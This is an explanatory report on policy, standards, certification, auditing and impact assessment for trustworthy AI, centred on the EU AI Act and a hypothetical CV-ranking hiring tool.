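# Non-technical means of making AI systems trustworthy: policy, standards, certification, auditing and institutions

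## What non-technical methods are and why they were proposed

Non-technical methods are the rules, organisational measures and outside checks used to make AI systems trustworthy. Examples include a law that requires a company to test its product before selling it, a certificate from an independent laboratory, and a course that teaches staff when to doubt a computer's advice. Technical methods, by contrast, work on the design of the system itself.

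In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer that receives about two thousand applications a year uses it to choose whom to interview. The vendor's engineers can take technical measures, such as cleaning the training data, comparing the scores of men and women, and having the tool display reasons for each score. But they cannot control whether recruiters read past the first page of the ranking, whether a rejected applicant can find out that software ranked her, or whether anyone outside the two companies looks at the results.

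### The 2019 Guidelines

The best-known statement of the division is in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up this independent group in June 2018 and asked it for two papers, one on ethics and one on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A draft of the ethics paper drew more than 500 comments, and the final text followed on 8 April 2019. It describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. To be robust, a system has to hold up both technically and in the social setting where people use it.

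Under these headings the group placed seven requirements, which it drew from a short set of ethical principles:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Several requirements for trustworthy AI already cover more than the software. Transparency extends to the business model behind a system, fairness includes involving the people concerned throughout the system's life, and accountability includes redress for people the system harms, which programming cannot provide.

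The Guidelines therefore offer both technical and non-technical methods for meeting the requirements. The technical ones include system architectures that rule out certain behaviour, methods of explanation, and testing. The eight non-technical ones are listed below, each with an example from the CV-ranking case.

| Method | What it could mean for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Regulation | A law obliges the vendor to test the tool and the employer to supervise its use |
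| Codes of conduct | The vendor publishes a promise never to infer an applicant's age |
| Standardisation | Experts agree on one way to measure unequal scoring |
| Certification | An independent body confirms in writing that the tool meets stated requirements |
| Governance frameworks | The employer names a manager who answers for the tool |
| Education and awareness | Recruiters learn what a score does and does not tell them |
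| Stakeholder participation | The employer consults staff representatives and applicants before buying |
| Diverse design teams | The vendor's team includes people whose careers do not fit the usual CV |

The methods on the list differ in who can use them. Only a state can regulate, while each company decides who is on its design teams. The methods also differ in what they give outsiders. An applicant's lawyer can cite a certificate or a legal duty, but a training course or an internal code leaves the judgement to the company that adopted it, unless someone else has the right to inspect. The group cautioned that even a certificate can never replace responsibility and needs accountability arrangements beside it, including ways to have a decision reviewed and put right.

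The line between technical and non-technical methods is also not sharp. A log of every ranking the tool makes is a technical feature and a duty to read that log is a non-technical measure, but each is useless without the other.

In July 2020, after a trial with companies and other organisations, the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the requirements into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Developers and users of AI fill it in themselves, and the process gives outsiders no way to check whether they answered honestly.

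### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy. But people can easily trust something without knowing whether it is trustworthy. A recruiter may trust a CV-ranking tool because its screens look professional, and an applicant may welcome it because she has had enough of human recruiters, though neither has learned anything about the ranking. Similarly, findings collected in *Conditional Values* (2026) show that people's trust in AI is associated with their attitudes to governments and corporations, and that distrust of humans can, under some conditions, increase trust in AI.

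In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust has value for those who place it only if they place it well, and that misplaced trust mainly serves people in the business of duping others. Polls cannot show who deserves trust, she argued, because even fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong. *Conditional Values* reports that Busuioc and Maggetti (2026) apply the same idea to AI policy, arguing that trust should be calibrated to demonstrated trustworthiness and that more trust should not be a goal in itself. Official language still blurs trust and trustworthiness. The European Commission's outline *AI Act* says the EU's law on AI "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", which could mean either that the technology will be safer or that the public will be more confident in it.

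ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". By this definition, a CV-ranking tool that treats everyone fairly is still not trustworthy if nobody can check that it does. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on what happens to oversight when AI systems change, quotes this definition and explains that reliability is only one component of trustworthiness, alongside others such as accountability and privacy.

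Some philosophers reject the term "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called it conceptual nonsense and saw it as a tool for ethics washing, the use of ethical talk to improve an image without changing conduct. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes the dispute and later work that adapts theories of trust to machines. The objection has some force, since a machine such as an alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray her. However, the vendor and the employer behind the CV-ranking tool can betray people's trust, and non-technical methods act mostly on them.

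The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. Many philosophers would call him reliable but not trustworthy. Laws, audits and fines produce this kind of conduct. A job applicant has good reason to prefer it to unfair treatment, but she can count on it only while the employer expects somebody to check.

### Why design alone does not settle the matter

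Even if the vendor has done everything right, the employer has no good way to know it. The economist George Akerlof gave the standard account of this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer does not.

Some invented figures for the CV-ranking tool show how this works. Half the tools on sale are good and worth €10,000 a year to an employer; the other half are poor and worth €2,000. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, €6,000. If a good tool costs €7,000 a year to build and maintain, careful vendors lose money and leave the market. Only poor tools remain, employers come to expect this, and the price drops to €2,000. Selling a good tool for €8,000 would have benefited both the vendor and the employer, but the sale never happens. Akerlof also discussed "counteracting institutions",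 such as guarantees, that reduce the uncertainty about quality.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the market for AI fits this pattern. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought that a company which handles AI more responsibly will probably do better financially, but only 14% considered themselves good at assessing the risks. The survey is small, but the diagnosis does not rest on it alone. The paper's remedy is harder to accept than its diagnosis because the paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification.

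Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *When Life Gives You AI*. Participants worked through three tasks, one of which was to spot fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. The researchers varied the share of bad systems and whether participants saw an accuracy score for each system or no information. In a further condition, with many bad systems, participants saw both accuracy and the quality of the data, which stood for how well a system would cope with new cases. People without information used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad, and they learned only slowly. The accuracy score alone helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems in the pool, though it helped less when bad systems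 dominated. Even with both kinds of information, participants who could identify systems that were right 90% of the time handed them only about 58% of the decisions, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned by always delegating.

So a short, true label can help a buyer a good deal. The researchers supplied the label in the experiment, but in a real market the vendor writes it and gains from making it flattering. O'Neill's general point in the lecture is that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a fraud that anyone can detect fails. Even honest vendors have a reason to keep quiet, because a company that documents its tool's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a silent rival avoids that exposure, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe. Companies can also easily abandon good intentions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues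 note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft its Ethics & Society division.

Job applicants are worse off than the employers who buy AI hiring tools. They neither choose nor pay for the tool, and they can avoid it only by not applying. The European Commission notes, using hiring decisions as an example, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. Better information for employers would not necessarily help applicants, because an employer might be satisfied with a tool that saves time and finds competent staff while pushing older applicants down the list. So although buyers' lack of information is a reason to introduce certificates and labels, the applicants' position is an argument for duties that apply whatever the buyer wants.

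A system's effects also depend on how it is used. The vendor may have tested its tool on applications for office jobs and advised recruiters to read every CV. If the employer uses it for warehouse jobs and rejects everyone below the top fifty unread, the consequences for applicants are quite different, even though the code is the same. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers other uses that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. A test before sale can cover the intended purpose and some of the misuse, but finding the rest requires someone to watch the tool in use.

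Researchers have studied non-technical methods too little. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, found that the papers focused on system features and user perceptions and gave too little attention to regulation, corporate governance and market incentives.

None of this proves that outside checks work. O'Neill says that a system of accountability can give people an incentive to behave well and give others evidence for deciding whom to trust, but she judges that some systems do neither. Tick-box targets can distract staff from their work, and reports that only specialists can read do not help anyone else decide whom to trust. She also points out that public trust fell during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability. Better checks can also expose more misconduct, so this decline does not show that the checks failed,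 but it is a reason not to prescribe more of them without evidence that they work.

### How the basic checks fit together

A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods others can apply and check. For example, a standard might specify how to measure whether a CV-ranking tool scores older and younger applicants differently, and the vendor then builds and tests its tool accordingly. A certification is a written statement that the tool meets the requirements, issued by a certification body that is independent of the vendor and has examined the tool. The employer using the tool may know as little about the certification body as about the tool, so an accreditation body examines the certification body and officially recognises its competence, which is called accreditation. After a year of use, an auditor who neither built the tool nor runs it examines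 it systematically against stated criteria, using data that includes the employer's real applicants. The auditor can find problems the certification body could not, such as that CVs ranked below the top fifty go unread.

The chain of certification has to end somewhere, and it ends with the accreditation body, which nobody certifies. That body's authority comes from the state, so a buyer who doubts the state's competence gets little assurance from the certificate.

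EU product law has its own terms for parts of this chain. A conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a product meets the legal requirements, and a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments when the law requires an outside assessor. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Outside assessment is less common than these terms suggest. For example, the vendor of a CV-ranking tool may carry out the conformity assessment itself.

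### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main attempt so far to turn these methods into binding law. It sorts AI by risk. It bans the riskiest practices, nine by the European Commission's count, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are subject to the law's full set of duties because of what people use them for. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The many remaining systems have few or no duties.

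A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which covers employment, education, credit and other fields. It can also be, or be part of, a product, such as a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

The EU AI Act then assigns duties by role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes six roles, including importers and distributors, but two matter most. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Here that is the vendor, even if it bought all the code from a subcontractor. The deployer, here the employer, uses the system in its own work. Most duties concerning design, testing and documentation fall on the provider. The deployer has fewer duties, which according to the law firm Taylor Wessing include informing workers and their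 representatives before the system goes into use at the workplace, and telling people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. Under certain conditions, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models, on which a vendor might build its tool, have separate obligations.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records, on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the Act were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. With the amendment, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is as follows.

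| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, duties on AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
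| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Accounts of the amendment give different dates for its adoption because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates from 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists the date of signature as 8 July, the date used in the regulation's official title. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

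The sixteen-month delay matters more than its length suggests, because the new dates also determine which existing systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. If the vendor lawfully sells its CV-ranking tool before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the tool is exempt. The European Union's legislators specified that one such sale also exempts later copies of the same model. Tools intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Tools for private employers have no such deadline, so until a significant redesign, applicants have to rely on older law, chiefly on data protection and discrimination. Vendors update software often, so much will depend on which updates the authorities consider significant.

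## Turning dignity, agency and other principles into duties that can be checked

An inspector can check whether an employer told applicants about a CV-ranking tool before they applied, but cannot measure whether the tool respects their dignity or their agency, which is roughly their ability to make their own choices and influence what happens to them. Lawmakers, standards writers and companies go from broad principles like these to checkable facts in six steps, shown here for one value.

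| Step | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something people think worth protecting | Human agency |
| Principle | A general rule for protecting it | People should have a say in decisions about their lives |
| Requirement | What a system and the people around it must achieve | Rejected applicants can have their ranking reconsidered |
| Duty | A requirement that binds a particular party | The employer must offer a review by a person |
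| Control | A routine that carries out the duty | A recruiter who has not seen the score rereads the CV within ten working days |
| Evidence | A record from which an outsider can check the control | A log of requests, reviewers, dates and outcomes |

An auditor reads the table from the bottom up, starting with the log. She checks whether the reviews took place, then whether they gave applicants any real influence. Every step involved a choice that she can question. For example, the idea of agency doesn't imply a figure of ten working days, and another employer could defend three weeks.

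Writers also use the labels loosely. The seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines, for example, reappear as "principles" in the preamble of the AI Act.

### Dignity and agency in the source texts

The EU's bill of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000), opens with the words "Human dignity is inviolable." The same chapter contains the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery, so its drafters had grave violations in mind. The Charter has no article on personal agency. An applicant who wants some influence over how she is ranked must rely on narrower rights, such as access to data about her, protection from discrimination and a remedy before a court. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it applies to private employers mostly through other legislation.

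The 2019 Guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand and question how a system works. The High-Level Expert Group on AI explained dignity as the intrinsic worth of every human being, so nobody should treat people "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". A CV-ranking tool does sift, sort and score people, so whether it respects their dignity depends on whether it treats them "merely" as objects. For agency, the group asked that AI systems empower people and allow them to make informed decisions.

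UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted by the organisation's General Conference in November 2021, refers to dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm "as a compass". It is intended to give societies a basis for rejecting AI technologies as well as accepting them. It discusses agency partly as a long-term concern, since AI could challenge people's special sense of experience and agency. All 193 member states backed the text, but applying it is voluntary. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) welcomed it as the first truly global framework on AI.

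The fullest definitions are in the explanatory report to the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 7 of the treaty only obliges states to have measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". According to the explanatory report, respecting dignity means acknowledging the worth of each individual whatever their background, and not dehumanising people or "reduc[ing] them to mere data points". It also means not making AI systems seem human in a way that interferes with human dignity. The report treats autonomy as one aspect of dignity and defines it as the capacity for self-determination, which requires individuals to have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. In a passage on democracy, the report defines agency as the capacity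 to form an opinion and act on it, and distinguishes it from influence, the capacity to affect decisions made on one's behalf.

Some philosophers, such as the bioethicist Ruth Macklin in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), argue that dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. Whether dignity is a separate value matters when people consent. If an applicant freely agrees to let an employer grade her whole private life, her autonomy is arguably intact, but someone who thinks dignity is separate can still object. EU lawmakers took this second view when they banned social scoring without an exception for consent.

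### What the Framework Convention binds states to do

Unlike the Guidelines and the UNESCO text, the treaty creates legal obligations for states that ratify it, as GPPi, a Berlin think tank, points out. It is not yet in force. According to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty*, it takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified the treaty. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

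Even if the treaty were in force, it would give job applicants at a private company limited help. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state only has to "address risks and impacts" and may choose how. According to the declarations reproduced on Overheid.nl, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the duties of the employer with the CV-ranking tool would still come from that Act.

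### From dignity to bans

EU lawmakers started from the principle of dignity, that nobody may treat people merely as objects, and derived the requirement that AI must not covertly steer people or score them as citizens. They made this a duty for both providers and deployers by banning certain practices outright in the AI Act. The Act's preamble cites respect for human dignity as one reason for the bans on manipulation and social scoring.

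The ban on manipulation covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The EU's AI Act bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The European Commission's 2021 draft applied the ban to public authorities, and the final Act extends it to private companies.

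Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool buys data on applicants' missed rent payments and quarrels with neighbours, and uses it to lower their rank. The data comes from housing but harms applicants in employment, so the vendor has very probably broken the law. The ban does not cover a score based on qualifications and past jobs.

As a control, the vendor can keep a list of permitted data sources and program the tool to refuse all others. The evidence is the list, the log of refused inputs and the name of the person who approved each change. These records are weak proof that the vendor did not use banned data, because a vendor that secretly bought rent data would be unlikely to list it. An inspector therefore also needs the vendor's invoices and access to the tool.

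Checkable duties leave out much of what the source texts mean by dignity. The Guidelines oppose any treatment of people as objects, but the ban on manipulation requires significant harm. If a recruitment chatbot tricks an applicant into revealing her salary expectations and she still gets the job at a fair wage, the manipulation is probably legal.

More of the principle is lost when dignity becomes a duty to disclose the use of AI. The Framework Convention responds to the concern that machines imitate people and reduce them to data points. Its articles turn this concern into a rule that each state "shall seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The AI Act has a firmer version of the rule, but an employer can meet it by putting one line of text above a chatbot that interviews an applicant for twenty minutes and rejects her. She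 knows she was talking to a machine, but she may still feel like a data point because nobody at the company has given her any thought.

The treaty does allow stricter measures. Article 16 requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### From agency to notice, explanation, oversight and contest

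Bans alone don't protect agency, because even a permitted tool can leave an applicant with no say. Suppose the employer fills ten vacancies a year, and each attracts about 200 applicants. The tool compares each CV with the vendor's data on earlier hiring, gives it a score from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters a ranked list. For each vacancy, they read the top fifty CVs and invite ten people to interview. In a year, they read 500 of the 2,000 CVs, and the other 1,500 applicants receive a rejection that no person considered. One of them, ranked 137th for a warehouse job, has a four-year gap in her CV because she was caring for her father.

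The law gives her four kinds of protection, most of them in the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems.

**Notice.** The employer's duty to tell her about the tool comes first, because she cannot object to a ranking she has never heard of.

If the decision significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her fundamental rights, she can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

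**Human oversight.** The vendor must design the tool so that people can understand its output, disregard it and stop the tool. The employer must assign competent staff to oversee it. This protects her only if those staff step in, which they may not do in practice.

The AI Act lets a person affected by an employer's decision complain to a public authority but gives her no right to have the employer reconsider. For that, she must rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already applies. It generally prohibits decisions with significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

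The woman ranked 137th can use the GDPR because nobody read her CV. If a recruiter glanced at each of the 1,500 low-ranked CVs for five seconds, the employer could argue that a human took the decision and that she no longer had the right to contest it, although her chances would hardly have changed. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this argument in the 2023 SCHUFA case, which concerned a credit agency. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

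Turning principles into duties also loses part of what they promise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, people should have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives, but the AI Act does not let an applicant opt out of being ranked by software. She is mostly given information, and even that is limited. The report acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot access the precise path to a result. It adds that states must weigh disclosure against trade secrets and other interests, and suggests that an explanation could be a list of the factors a system considers. The employer could send the same list, such as "experience, qualifications, continuity of employment", to all 2,000 applicants, and it would not tell the woman that her four years of care put her in 137th place.

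Under Article 14 of the treaty, affected people should receive enough information to contest a decision and, "where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself". An applicant for a warehouse job could then argue that the employer should not rank candidates by CV at all. EU law is narrower on this point, because the AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the individual decision.

### Three controls for the CV-ranking tool

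An employer can turn the principle "applicants keep their agency" into three controls. These go somewhat further than the law, which does not specify, for example, who should reread a CV.

| Control | Record that proves it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The application form states, before the applicant submits it, that software ranks CVs and what it looks at | The version of the form each applicant saw, with the time of submission | Whether she read or understood it |
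| Any rejected applicant can ask why, and receives the two or three points that most affected her own rank | A register of requests and replies, with dates, and a yearly test of whether the stated points really drive the score | Whether the reply was of any use to her |
| Any rejected applicant can correct or add facts and have a recruiter who has not seen the score reread her CV | A log with the reviewer, the time spent, the outcome and the reason | Whether reviewers feel free to disagree with the tool |

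The controls depend on one another. The woman ranked 137th learns from the form that software is involved. She learns from the reply that the gap counted against her, so she knows what to write when she asks for the review. Without that explanation, she could only ask the recruiter to look again.

The records can also mislead. Suppose six of the 1,500 unread applicants ask for a review in the first year. The others may have been content with the result, or they may have missed a link in grey type at the bottom of the rejection email. To find out, the employer could phone thirty rejected applicants and ask whether they knew they could request a review. It could also have a recruiter read a random hundred of the unread CVs. If eight of those applicants deserved an interview, the ranking probably passed over about 120 deserving applicants that year, and a review procedure that only six people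 used has not protected most of them.

### The VCIO model

Companies can use an existing general method for such translations, the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group, convened by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, published it in *From Principles to Practice* (2020).

A criterion states what must be true for the value to be fulfilled. An indicator is a question used to assess how far the criterion is met, and the observables are its possible answers, ranked from best to worst. In one of the group's examples, the value is transparency and a criterion is that the origin of the data is disclosed. The indicator is whether anyone documented that origin, and the observables range from complete logging of all training and operating data to no logging.

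The group proposed summarizing the answers in a label like the energy label on a refrigerator, with grades from A to G for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The grade a system needs depends on its use, particularly how much harm it could do and how much people depend on its decisions. A song recommender can have a poor transparency grade without much harm to anyone, but a tool that filters job applicants cannot.

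Agency is not among the six values, so the employer has to write that part itself. The criterion might be that rejected applicants can have their case reconsidered. The indicator would be how often a recruiter who has not seen the score rereads the CV on request. "Always, within ten working days and with written reasons" would earn an A, "only after a lawyer's letter" an E, and "never" a G.

The method's main advantage is that it opens choices to criticism. A works council or an applicants' association can dispute whether ten days deserves an A, but it can do little with a promise to respect agency. The method's weak point is how it combines grades. Suppose the employer earns an A for notice, an A for explanations and a G for reviews. If A counts as seven points and G as one, the average is five, or a C, which looks respectable even though applicants still cannot get any decision changed.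 If the worst grade counts instead, the result is a G. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether good information can make up for a lack of influence, and that ethical choice is easy to miss in a formula.

### Whether principles are empty

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known argument that this kind of work cannot rest on principles in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many statements on AI ethics had by then converged on principles much like those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt replied that medicine can work with broad principles because it has four things that AI development lacks:

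- **Common aims and duties to the person served.** Doctors are supposed to put the patient's interests first. The vendor's engineers work for a company whose customer is the employer, and the applicant is neither.
- **A professional history and norms.** Medicine has long traditions about what a good doctor does. Software developers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable shared culture.
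- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, reviewed procedures and a stock of past cases.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor can lose her licence. A developer of hiring software has none to lose.

Mittelstadt also suspected that agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they mean. The treaty's explanatory report confirms part of this, stating that the principles were "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly. This vagueness helps governments with very different laws sign the same text, but it delays the dispute until somebody has to decide whether agency includes a right to refuse the ranking.

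Other critics suspect bad faith. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argued that companies and governments often turn to ethics as a softer substitute for law. Thomas Metzinger based his complaint of ethics washing on his experience in the EU's expert group, where he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry representatives and others insisted on removing the term. The published Guidelines instead discuss citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns".

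The best reply to the charge is the legislation that followed. Less than six years later, the EU banned social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. The AI Act's preamble names the 2019 Guidelines, and most of their seven requirements have a counterpart in the Act's articles.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main counterpart in the AI Act | What is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14, 26 and 86 | No right to refuse the tool or have its result reconsidered |
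| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Few figures; standards are to supply the detail |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Privacy itself stays with the GDPR |
| Transparency | Articles 12, 13 and 50 | The business model behind a system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, on bias in data | No limit on unequal results; diverse teams remain voluntary |
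| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95, on voluntary codes | Almost everything, apart from energy records for general-purpose models |
| Accountability | Articles 17, 43, 85 and 99 | Compensation for people harmed |

The Guidelines probably contributed the Act's list of topics, but the match between the two does not prove that the Guidelines led to the Act. Data protection and product safety law already covered some of the same topics, and the Act took its conformity assessments and notified bodies from product law. Well-being, the requirement that fits product law least, is also the one that stayed voluntary.

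In December 2021 AlgorithmWatch praised UNESCO's text for giving rights to affected people, which it said were "sorely missing" in the draft AI Act. The final Act includes a right to complain and a right to an explanation. UNESCO's text may have helped bring this about, though so did years of pressure from campaigners and the European Parliament. Principles can also take effect through the courts. The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's principles can help interpret human rights and so shape how those rights develop.

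The accusation of delay is harder to settle. The first high-risk duties for recruitment tools will apply more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines. But the European Commission proposed the Act only two years after the Guidelines, and nobody can know whether it would have moved faster without them. The latest postponement happened because standards and authorities were not ready in time.

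Mittelstadt claimed only that principles *alone* are not enough, and he himself called for binding accountability, so none of this refutes him. The AI Act supplies some of the legal accountability he found lacking, but it does not make the vendor's engineers owe loyalty to applicants, and proven methods are still scarce. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine reviews of research on AI governance from 2020 to 2024. The reviews often discussed principles such as transparency, privacy and accountability, but only some described concrete mechanisms such as audit procedures or ethics committees, and few analysed how principles conflict inside organisations. The search covered two digital libraries and one person did the screening, so the study may have missed useful methods. Still, an employer looking in that literature for a tested way to protect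 applicants' agency would have found many definitions of the goal and little evidence about which controls achieve it.

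## Assessing impact before use, with the people affected

An impact assessment is a documented study, made before and during use, of whom a system may harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. An employer that considers controls for its hiring system only after the first complaint has already signed the contract, trained its recruiters and rejected many people. Governments have required similar studies for dams and motorways since the 1970s, and the GDPR has required them for risky uses of personal data since 2018.

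### The steps, with the CV-ranking tool

The employer first describes the tool and its purpose. A usable description would include how many CVs the tool ranks and the fact that nobody reads those below the top fifty. "Software that supports recruitment" is too vague to assess. The vendor can explain how the ranking works, but only the employer knows what happens to the low-ranked CVs, so neither can do the assessment well alone.

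The next step is to list the people affected. "Applicants" is too broad, because the tool may treat most of them well and still fail those with career gaps, foreign qualifications or a disability that has shaped their working life. Recruiters belong on the list too, since they may lose the habit of reading CVs.

The employer then rates each possible harm for severity and likelihood. Severity covers how grave the harm is for one person, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo. On an invented scale from 1 to 4, part of the result might look like this:

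| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers rank low because of gaps in their CVs | 3 | 4 | Stop the tool from using gaps, then test the ranking again |
| A thief copies all 2,000 applicants' files | 4 | 1 | Delete files six months after each vacancy closes |
| Some applicants receive the same email twice | 1 | 4 | Correct the mailing list |

Many organisations multiply the severity and likelihood ratings, which gives the theft and the duplicate emails the same score of 4 even though the theft is more severe. It is safer to sort harms by severity first and use likelihood only to order harms of similar severity. The ratings and the expected effects of the measures are guesses until somebody tests them. For example, if the vendor removes employment gaps as an input, the tool may still infer them from the dates of each job.

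Deciding whether to go ahead is the easiest step to skip, because by then several people have spent weeks on the project. The employer can guard against this by writing down in advance what result would make it cancel the project. For example, it could agree not to buy the tool if, in a test on last year's applications, a recruiter reads a hundred CVs that the tool ranked below fiftieth and finds more than three applicants who deserved an interview.

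If the employer goes ahead, it publishes the assessment so that outsiders can dispute it. It repeats the assessment on a schedule and whenever the vendor changes the model or recruiters use the tool for a new kind of job. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* follow a similar sequence for public authorities. They add an initial screening stage, with one list of systems that always need an assessment and another of systems that never do, and they provide for an expert audit.

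### Canada's scoring, worked through

Canada's federal government turns most of these steps into a score. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The directive doesn't apply to private employers, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes appointments to the public service among the decisions covered. Tools that only produce scores or recommendations are also covered, according to the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments. So if the vendor sold its CV-ranking tool to a federal department, the department would have to complete the questionnaire.

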